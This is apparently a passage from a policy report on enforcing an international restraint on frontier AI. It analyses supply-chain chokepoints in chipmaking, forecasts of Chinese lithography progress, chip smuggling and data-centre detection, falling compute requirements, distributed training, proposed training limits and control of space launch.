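|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three main firms | 74% between them |
| AI chips, by designer | Nvidia and its rivals | 86% Nvidia |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Mostly TSMC | 92% in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 100% between them, about 57% the largest |
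| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few others | 90% TSMC |

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, where 1 means a single producer, design software scores 0.20, memory 0.42, packaging 0.81 and EUV 1.

A holder should be wary of some of these figures. Nvidia's share reflects what customers prefer to buy, and companies such as Amazon and Huawei design their own AI chips. The packaging share covers CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own process, so it may overstate how hard it would be to switch suppliers. The Taiwan figure dates from a 2021 study. ASML's share is the most reliable because no other company sells EUV machines.

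ASML itself buys scarce inputs. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on about 5,100 suppliers. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes its mirrors and lenses, and does its EUV work through a subsidiary that ASML partly owns and that deals only with ASML. ASML's contracts also bar its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. A rival therefore has to replicate much of this supplier network as well as ASML itself.

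ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and the memory makers are South Korean and American, so a target would need more than one friendly supplier to get around an embargo.

China also controls a scarce input further up the supply chain. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and in 2024 it banned exports of gallium to the United States. Akimitsu points out that the availability of such an input matters much more than its price. If gallium makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise adds less than 1 percent to that cost. But gallium is a by-product of processing aluminium ore, which many countries have. China has such a large share because it built the refineries, and other countries could build their own.

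### Chips compared with uranium

Sastry and colleagues include an appendix comparing computing power to uranium. Chips are a much better chokepoint than uranium in terms of the number of producers. More than a dozen countries have developed centrifuges independently, while only one company has managed to sell EUV machines.

Chips are much harder to detect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and the plants that process them can leave traces that inspectors know how to look for. A chip in a crate gives off no such signs, and smugglers have already moved many chips. The machines that make chips are easier to watch. An EUV system weighs about 180 tonnes, according to *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026). ASML ships it in large cargo planes, and the customer needs a lot of help to install, calibrate and service it. For an inspector, the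 closest equivalent of an enrichment plant is therefore a fab full of lithography machines.

The biggest difference between leading-edge chips and highly enriched uranium is in their ordinary uses. Highly enriched uranium has few, but leading-edge chips go into phones and data centres, and the first EUV machines mainly made chips for phones. An embargo on the machines hurts all of those buyers, the great majority of whom have no dangerous project in mind. A country that learns to make its own chips can also sell them to its own phone companies, and the sales help to pay for its next attempt. A secret bomb programme had no such source of income, because weapons-grade uranium has no consumer market.

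### Making do with older machines

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Most chips still come from deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 or 248 nanometres and so print coarser patterns. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, focus the light further through a layer of very pure water.

A chipmaker without EUV can still print a fine layer by multi-patterning, which means printing it in several passes, each adding lines between those of the last. This fully substitutes for EUV in only one generation of chips, known as 7 nanometre (nm), though the name no longer corresponds to any particular measurement. TSMC began making 7 nm chips this way in 2018 with immersion DUV machines, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses the same method today. TSMC has since moved on to 2 nm.

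Each extra pass could ruin the chip. Suppose a design has ten critical layers and every pass leaves 99 percent of the chips undamaged. About 90 percent of the chips survive with one pass per layer, but only 67 percent survive with four. Each pass also takes up machine time, so a fab with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers.

Below 7 nm these penalties become severe. TrendForce (2025) relays reports that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with as few as 33 percent of the chips working. Assuming that 80 percent of TSMC's chips work, each working SMIC chip would then cost about 3.6 times as much as one of TSMC's. A phone company couldn't compete at that price, but a government might pay it for a project it considered important.

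The main obstacles to making 5 nm chips without EUV are therefore cost and defects, at least so far. EUV is economically necessary, and each generation brings it closer to being physically necessary. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) say in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that no current alternative to ASML's machines exists at 5 nm and below, but they also make the weaker claim that multi-patterning is becoming less competitive there.

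For a country restricted to multi-patterning, the scarce input is the immersion DUV machine, and its supply is nearly as concentrated. ASML had 98.7 percent of the market in 2024 and the Japanese firm Nikon had the rest. But China already owns a large fleet. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and it can still buy one immersion model that is good enough for 7 nm.

### A forecast from ASML's own history

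*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) estimates how long China would take to make these machines itself, based on how long ASML took. It forecasts when Chinese immersion DUV machines will make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale, and when Chinese EUV machines will do the same for 5 nm chips.

One of their two methods adds the time the global industry needed to the date when China started. For EUV, that time was 23 years, from the formation of a research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm production in 2020. China would therefore reach the same point in 2038 if its effort began with a government plan in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021.

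The other method compares China's best machine with an early ASML machine. In 2025 a Chinese government project had an EUV prototype that Low and colleagues judge roughly equal to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC reached 5 nm production 12 to 14 years after those shipments. At the same pace, China would reach it between 2037 and 2039.

| Milestone | Method | Chinese starting date | Years to add | Result |
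|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Industry | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Product | 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Industry | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Product | 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

The paper takes two dates from these ranges, the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, as starting points for forecasters to adjust.

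The United States persuaded the Netherlands to block an EUV sale to China in 2019, and no EUV machine has legally gone there since. If the EUV ranges are right, denial will have lasted 18 to 25 years before China can replace the machines it was denied. That is much longer than the few years the uranium monopoly lasted, but well short of the fifty years or more that a long restraint would need.

All four ranges depend on the history of one company, ASML, which could mislead in either direction. ASML was the pioneer and had to find out what worked, so a copier should be faster. But ASML also succeeded at a stage where Canon and Nikon fell behind, so ranges based only on its history leave out the possibility that China's effort stalls for good.

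Low and colleagues list several reasons why China might be early. It can skip ASML's dead ends, such as the years ASML spent on xenon before switching to tin droplets as the source of EUV light. It can steal designs, take apart the DUV machines it owns and buy used parts through intermediaries. It can also hire people, which may matter most. People in the Chinese EUV project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Hiring has helped before at SMIC, where a chief executive who came from TSMC and Samsung raised the share of working 14 nm chips from 3 to 95 percent in less than a year.

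Money is unlikely to run short, since a state fund is looking to invest $48 billion in chips and names lithography as a target. AI could speed up the software, the simulations and perhaps the experiments, though Low and colleagues consider the size of this effect highly uncertain. Someone might also find a different way to produce the light, and a group linked to Tsinghua University wants to use a particle accelerator. If that worked, it could make the current method of producing EUV light unnecessary, as the centrifuge did with gaseous diffusion, but a working light source is still a long way from a machine that prints chips.

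The reasons to expect a later date concern customers and suppliers more than science. Manufacturers improve a new lithography machine by running real wafers in a busy fab, and Chinese fabs have avoided domestic machines whenever they could get ASML's. SMEE, the oldest Chinese lithography company, built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold almost none. Chinese chipmakers also have less experience than TSMC, so they are less able to tell whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step.

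Chinese firms also make less than 1 percent of the photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer) that China uses in the main types of DUV machine, and they have barely started making the EUV kind. If China built an EUV machine that needed Japanese photoresist, Japan would still control a chokepoint.

Other forecasters expect faster progress. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. His EUV prediction is closer to the slower forecasts than it appears, because ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. China could therefore have such machines in 2030 and still be a decade away from production. His DUV prediction does seem to conflict with the slower forecasts, unless he means a fully domestic machine that is not yet good enough to make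 7 nm chips in volume.

### Prototypes and production

Chinese announcements in 2026 mostly concern prototypes. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes a light source from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex. The company says that 90 percent of the components are domestic and that the light source will be ready for the market in three to five years. Its reported performance is far below what a fab needs, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Jo quotes experts who doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks the publicity may be meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. He remembers similar excitement over a Chinese DUV machine a few years ago and has yet to hear of it in mass production.

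The Chinese government's EUV prototype has produced light but no chips. DUV is further along, and SMIC has been testing a 28 nm immersion machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Tom's Hardware calls the plan for 20 machines in 2027 ambitious, because many critical parts still come from Japan and late deliveries have already held back production in 2026. Even at 20 a year, Chinese toolmakers would need nine years to build as many DUV machines as China imported in four years.

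Low and colleagues advise readers to ignore one-off announcements and watch whether fabs use the machines. This is sound advice for predicting when China will catch up commercially, but a coalition attempting restraint needs to know when a target could first make enough chips, whatever the cost.

That date could be much earlier. Suppose a forbidden project needs 100,000 chips and a poor production line gets 20 working chips from each wafer. The project then needs 5,000 wafers, which a pilot line finishing 500 a month could supply in ten months, though no company would run its business on such a line. The project would also need memory and packaging for every chip, so the holders at those stages would still have some power over it. Where 7 nm chips are good enough, the target can use SMIC's existing fabs without waiting for a Chinese machine.

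The long build time also helps the holders less than the warning-time model suggests. Outsiders already know a fair amount about China's lithography programme, but building a lithography machine breaks no agreement. The holders can withhold parts and make it harder for China to recruit their engineers, but these measures slow the work without ending it.

### Would one EUV machine be enough?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied having shipped any EUV system there, or any component made specifically for one. No supporting evidence has become public, and some people in the industry ridiculed the idea that anyone could secretly move 180 tonnes of delicate equipment.

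Gilli and colleagues accept that, if the suspicion were correct, China's engineers could learn a lot about individual components and something about why ASML arranged them as it did. The hard part would be making everything work together. An EUV machine has to keep thousands of linked processes within tolerances that are often smaller than an atom, and a small error in temperature, vibration or timing can ruin the output. ASML's staff learned how to manage this through years of trial and error with suppliers and customers, and engineers can't get that experience from the machine itself.

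A. Q. Khan's centrifuge customers had the same difficulty. The argument is convincing when a programme has only a machine and no one with experience of it. It is weaker for a programme that also employs former ASML engineers, as China's does, because they bring some of the missing experience.

Even a machine that nobody can copy could print chips for one forbidden project if the buyer could keep it running without ASML's spare parts and technicians. Gilli and colleagues doubt that physical access gives a buyer the ability to maintain such a machine at a competitive level. But a target that needs only a small quantity of chips might get enough from a machine that works badly and lasts only a year.

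### The MATCH Act

The United States is now trying to close the DUV route. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. Members of Congress introduced the bill in April 2026 and soon scaled it back, but Freifeld reported for Reuters that the new version kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion DUV machines.

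The bill was close to passing in early December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Scott's approval was the last the plan needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission.

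An embargo on new lithography machines doesn't affect the ones China already has, but those machines still need servicing. A company that can withdraw its technicians and withhold spare parts keeps some control over a machine it sold years ago. A uranium supplier has no similar control over a stolen kilogram, which can be used without the supplier's help.

The bill's sponsors want it to cover "chokepoint" equipment, which Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim Ricketts Risch Introduce MATCH Act* defines as tools that adversaries cannot make for themselves. This definition is sensible for deciding what to withhold today, but it also means the list should shrink each time a Chinese toolmaker learns to make one of the tools on it.

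ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limits on sales will only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Dassen has an interest in saying so, because China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. But Low and colleagues note that Chinese suppliers of other kinds of chipmaking tool had unusually high sales after earlier controls on those tools. A ban on ASML's immersion machines could likewise give Chinese lithography companies the customers they lack.

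A complete ban on immersion machines would therefore limit how many chips China can make over the next several years, but it would probably also bring forward the date when China no longer needs ASML. This may be a good trade for a government trying to stay ahead in a race it expects to be short. It looks much worse for a coalition that wants the chokepoint to last for decades. Such a coalition might do better to keep selling older machines and leave Chinese toolmakers without customers, although every machine sold adds to the number of chips China can make without anyone's permission.

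## Leading-edge chips: existing stocks, hidden data centres and doing more with less

Even a perfect embargo on chipmaking machines would leave companies with the AI chips they have already bought. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a figure from *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so the number of physical chips is probably different.

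According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. With steady growth at that rate, the latest year's chips account for 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold, and today's chips will soon be a small part of the total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* still rejects controlling only new chips, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

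### Tracking, watching and searching

*How to Catch a GPU* expects efforts to find hidden chips to fail before efforts to track new chips or monitor registered ones, because governments have a last resort for the other two tasks but not for hidden chips. If governments lose track of new chips, they can halt production, since only a handful of companies make the chips and their main components. If inspectors can't tell what a registered data centre is doing, they can cut its power.

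If governments can track new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Any chips they miss will wear out within several years, but algorithms can improve faster than the chips fail. Suppose that in one year a fifth of the hidden chips fail, while better algorithms cut the computing power a forbidden project needs to a third. The surviving chips could then support 2.4 times as many such projects as the full stock could at the start.

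A search would naturally begin with sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators could probably trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If housed together, those chips would have two-thirds of the capacity of the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

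Epoch AI calculates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government that could make them open their records would learn a great deal about the existing stock of chips. But Epoch AI's ownership data don't show which country the chips are in, and its total for China leaves out smuggled chips.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

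In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published that year's best estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) reports that smugglers may have taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a later finding, from September 2026, that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion in chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

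The estimated 660,000 smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3 percent of the world's. As with uranium in the 1940s, a small share of a large supply can be enough to start a project. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of individual calculations it takes, and an H100 running at half its top speed does about 10^15 of them a second. A project that obtained and linked all the smuggled chips would finish a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in under two months. A run of that size was still frontier scale at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

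The smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers. Smuggling was also easier than it would be under a strict agreement. In April 2026, a bill requiring companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised places was still going through Congress, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

### Measuring a data centre from above

Investigators who don't know where a data centre is can search for the building. Epoch AI finds candidates through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Its analysts then look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory.

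The cooling equipment is also a guide to the site's capacity, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. The analysts then calculate

electricity for the computers = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

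The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the number of chips, the analysts divide the result by the electricity each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

Permits provide a check on the analysts' estimates. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the documents often state how many there will be and how powerful they are. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

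Epoch AI thinks its estimates of the power used by a data centre's computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a bigger error. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

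When the database began in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026 its coverage had reached about 46 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI relies mostly on public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more. But most of these sites belong to companies that announce their plans and apply for permits, which a secret project would not do.

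Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* considers satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The large cooling towers that make a site recognisable are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller sites use the same kinds of cooling unit as hospitals and supermarkets. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single test, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one in the sample. The figure also assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state did try, the paper could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

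### How fast the requirement falls

Finding every site with 10,000 H100-equivalents helps only while a forbidden project needs that many, and the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study which found that the requirement falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft agreement, gives a still higher estimate.

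| Factor by which the requirement falls each year | Time to fall 100-fold | Time to fall 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A hundredfold fall would take a project from 10,000 chips, which satellites can probably find, to 100, which fit in a shipping container. Even at the slowest rate in the table, this would take less than seven years.

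The estimates vary so much partly because developers often keep their training figures secret, and partly because a model can do well on a test without being equally good at real work. Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. A tenfold gain each year would make the language model DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suspects that much of the improvement came from better training data.

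Some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent as much computing power to train. A cap on new training runs would not stop developers from saving computing power this way, since they could still distill existing models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both bring larger gains in larger training runs. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If most progress works this way, a cap on the size of training runs would also slow the gains in efficiency,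 which would help a threshold last. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

A threshold that stays fixed while efficiency improves permits more capable models every year. If efficiency triples every year, then after ten years a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could do what would take about 6 × 10^28 FLOP today, which is about twenty times the frontier scale of 2025.

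### Training over many sites

A developer could also spread the same amount of computing over many small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips have to combine their results after every training step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over ordinary home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites by having each one train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before they combine their changes. The sites therefore communicate up to 500 times less often. The resulting model is only slightly worse, but the gap grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the computing power, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as a single data centre for the same result.

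Developers have already used related methods to train fairly large models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet links, joining and leaving as they liked. The model is broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single data centres. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in frontier runs. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs was growing fivefold. If both trends continued, these runs would catch up in five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips for that this decade.

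The thousandfold gap is reassuring if governments want to regulate only the very largest models. It is much less reassuring if they want to cap training at 10^24 FLOP, as the draft agreement proposes, because the largest training run over the internet was already more than halfway to that limit.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a developer could also split a training run among several commercial cloud companies to keep each part below the size that governments regulate. The companies might notice this if they compared records of their customers' traffic, but competitors don't normally share such information.

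Barnett (2026) considers several responses in *The Closing Window*. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the model each could hold. This would help less if developers divided the model itself among sites, as some already do. Governments could also lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Both measures would subject many more people with no dangerous project to scrutiny.

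*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a more sweeping objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over all such computing. This overstates the difficulty as long as the most advanced models still come from a few enormous data centres. The objection will become more accurate if the amount of computing required keeps falling and training over the internet keeps improving.

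### Low limits and restricted research

Because of these trends, the draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, sets very low limits. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so developers could no longer train a model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models. Two other proposals set their bans at 10^27, a thousand times higher. The draft's limit is low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. At a factor of 3 a year, starting a thousand times lower adds a little over six years.

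Owners would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and devices built into the chips might later replace some inspections. Sixteen H100s at half speed would need about two years to complete a 10^24 FLOP run, so a single unmonitored cluster could not quickly break the ban. But it could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the approval rule for medium-sized runs would be hard to enforce on small clusters. A hundred such clusters together could reach 10^24 FLOP in a week, or in a few weeks allowing for the efficiency lost by spreading the work across them.

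The limit of 16 is also about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably find, so governments would have to enforce it using sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine any limit on chips. Sudden jumps are as much a concern as steady progress. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced computing requirements by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary improvement. The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

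Limits on chips would do little to enforce the research ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and the draft would let anyone own twice that many without monitoring.

Governments would therefore have to watch people. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, sting operations and lie detectors, whose reliability is unproven. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

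If a tenth of the research effort produced a tenth of the progress, a hundredfold fall in the requirement would take 42 years instead of about four. How long the restraint lasts may therefore depend more on the research ban than on the chips. But the slowdown could be smaller, since a few talented people can account for much of a field's progress. AI companies are also trying to automate research, and Scher expects copies of an AI system to be much harder to detect than human researchers.

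### The costs

The draft concedes that its plan would give up some of the benefits of more advanced AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and a government could abuse its power to track researchers and monitor computing. The draft argues that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This argument is strong for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but those who doubt it would see heavy surveillance with little benefit.

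Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that efficiency gains and smuggling have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It points to the strong models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built despite American controls. It proposes combining limits on training with checks on who uses cloud computing and controls on what people may ask advanced models to do. Several layers would be harder to get around than one, but they would also involve governments more in the ordinary use of AI.

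Others may find the draft too lenient, because it leaves the chips in existence. The draft acknowledges that a country could openly break the agreement and use the chips in its own data centres before others could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft keeps the chips so that people can continue to use current AI, and it relies on monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules.

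This choice leaves very little warning time, because a data centre the size of Colossus 2, with its chips at half speed, could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the proposed limit, in about eight days. Cutting the power afterwards would not undo the result, because the finished model needs only a few chips to run and, as Barnett points out, nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

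## Space launch

Companies now plan to put large numbers of AI chips in orbit. Inspectors cannot visit them there, and governments cannot cut their power as they could at a data centre on the ground, because satellites make their own electricity from sunlight. Whoever controls the rockets could refuse to carry the chips. Control of launch could also keep weapons out of orbit and, in the long run, hold back the settlement of other planets and stars, one of the irreversible steps that a long reflection would postpone.

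### Who can reach orbit

Rockets carried about 2,712 tonnes of spacecraft in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches*. SpaceX carried 82 percent of that mass. The next largest carrier, evidently the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), carried just under 10 percent. Launch attempts were less concentrated, with American companies making 193 of the year's 325, China 93 and Russia 17. In the second quarter of 2026 the largest carrier, again evidently SpaceX, carried 67 percent by BryceTech's count, though a few heavy payloads can shift a single quarter's figure.

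Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, which seems to sort satellites by owner, attributes 85 percent of the 2025 tonnage to the United States. Much of that is SpaceX's own Starlink communications satellites. SpaceX's share of launches therefore reflects its own demand for launches as well as its rivals' limited capacity.

Far more states can reach orbit than these shares suggest. By the end of 2025, eleven had launched a satellite on their own rockets: Russia (as the Soviet Union), the United States, France, Japan, China, Britain, India, Israel, Iran, North Korea and South Korea. Britain did so once, in 1971, and then stopped. France now launches through a European programme.

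The small launchers matter more when the forbidden cargo is light. A nuclear warhead weighs a few hundred kilograms, which most of these states could lift. Computing is much heavier because the chips need solar panels for power and radiators for cooling. In one scenario in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), 1,095 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket carry about 4 gigawatts of computing. At 150 tonnes a flight, that is about 41 tonnes per megawatt.

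At that ratio, 10,000 H100s drawing 10 megawatts would weigh about 410 tonnes, well over what CASC launched in 2025. A cluster of 100,000 would weigh about one and a half times what the whole world launched that year. But 16 H100s, the most that the draft AI agreement would leave unmonitored, would weigh about two-thirds of a tonne, and one ordinary satellite could carry them.

### Why rockets have no substitute on Earth

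A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second, fast enough to keep falling around the Earth instead of onto it. Getting a kilogram there takes about 34 megajoules, roughly the energy in a litre of petrol. The hard part is delivering that energy to the cargo. Jet engines need air, and the fastest jet aircraft reach only about 1 kilometre a second. A rocket carries everything it burns, so it works in a vacuum, but it also has to lift its own fuel. The rocket equation gives the price:

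Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where Δ*v* is the change in speed, *v*ₑ the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass at the start and *m*₁ the mass at the end. Allowing for gravity and air resistance, reaching orbit takes a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres a second. With exhaust at 3.5 kilometres a second, the rocket must start out about 15 times as heavy as it finishes, so 93 percent of what leaves the ground is propellant.

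An electromagnetic launcher would avoid this waste by leaving the power supply on the ground and pushing the cargo along a track with magnets. The track's length is *v*²/2*a*, where *a* is the acceleration. At three times the acceleration of gravity, which passengers can bear, the track would have to be over 1,000 kilometres long. At 1,000 times gravity it would need only about 3 kilometres, but few machines would survive that acceleration. The cargo would also meet the thickest air at its highest speed. Unless it was going fast enough to escape the Earth, it would still need a small rocket to stay in orbit rather than fall back down.

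Everything that leaves the Earth for good currently leaves on a rocket. A space elevator would need a cable reaching beyond 36,000 kilometres up, and no one can make a material strong enough for its weight at that length. Launches from the Moon could do without rockets, because the Moon has no air and a much lower escape speed. A 3-kilometre track could accelerate a payload to that speed at 100 times Earth's gravity. The lack of substitutes therefore makes rockets a chokepoint only for launches from Earth.

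Some of the results that holders of launch capacity might want to prevent don't require space launch. A state that wants to destroy a city can use a ground-based missile, and a company that wants to hide 100 chips can use a basement. Settling space is the only aim that always requires launch.

### Visible launches, hidden cargo

A rocket launch is one of the easiest human activities to detect. The exhaust contains hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which glow strongly at infrared wavelengths that the lower atmosphere absorbs. The ground looks dark to a satellite observing those wavelengths, so the plume stands out once the rocket has climbed above the thickest air. The United States has operated early-warning satellites of this kind since 1970. Most orbit at an altitude of 36,000 kilometres, where each can monitor about a third of the planet continuously. In 1991 they detected Iraqi Scud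 missiles, which are much smaller than any rocket that can reach orbit.

Analysts can follow a rocket's plume to work out where it started, where it is heading and roughly what type it is. Radars and telescopes then track whatever it leaves in orbit. None of this shows what the rocket is carrying, since a warhead and a telescope of the same weight would produce the same flight. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and linked the project to a satellite Russia had launched two years earlier. Russia denied it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite before launch.

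The warning also comes very late. A launch takes about a minute to detect, and the rocket reaches orbit in about nine, so a government that objects to the cargo has about eight minutes to decide whether to shoot down another country's rocket. Imaging satellites can photograph launch pads and engine tests years earlier, but the same pad can launch legal or illegal cargo.

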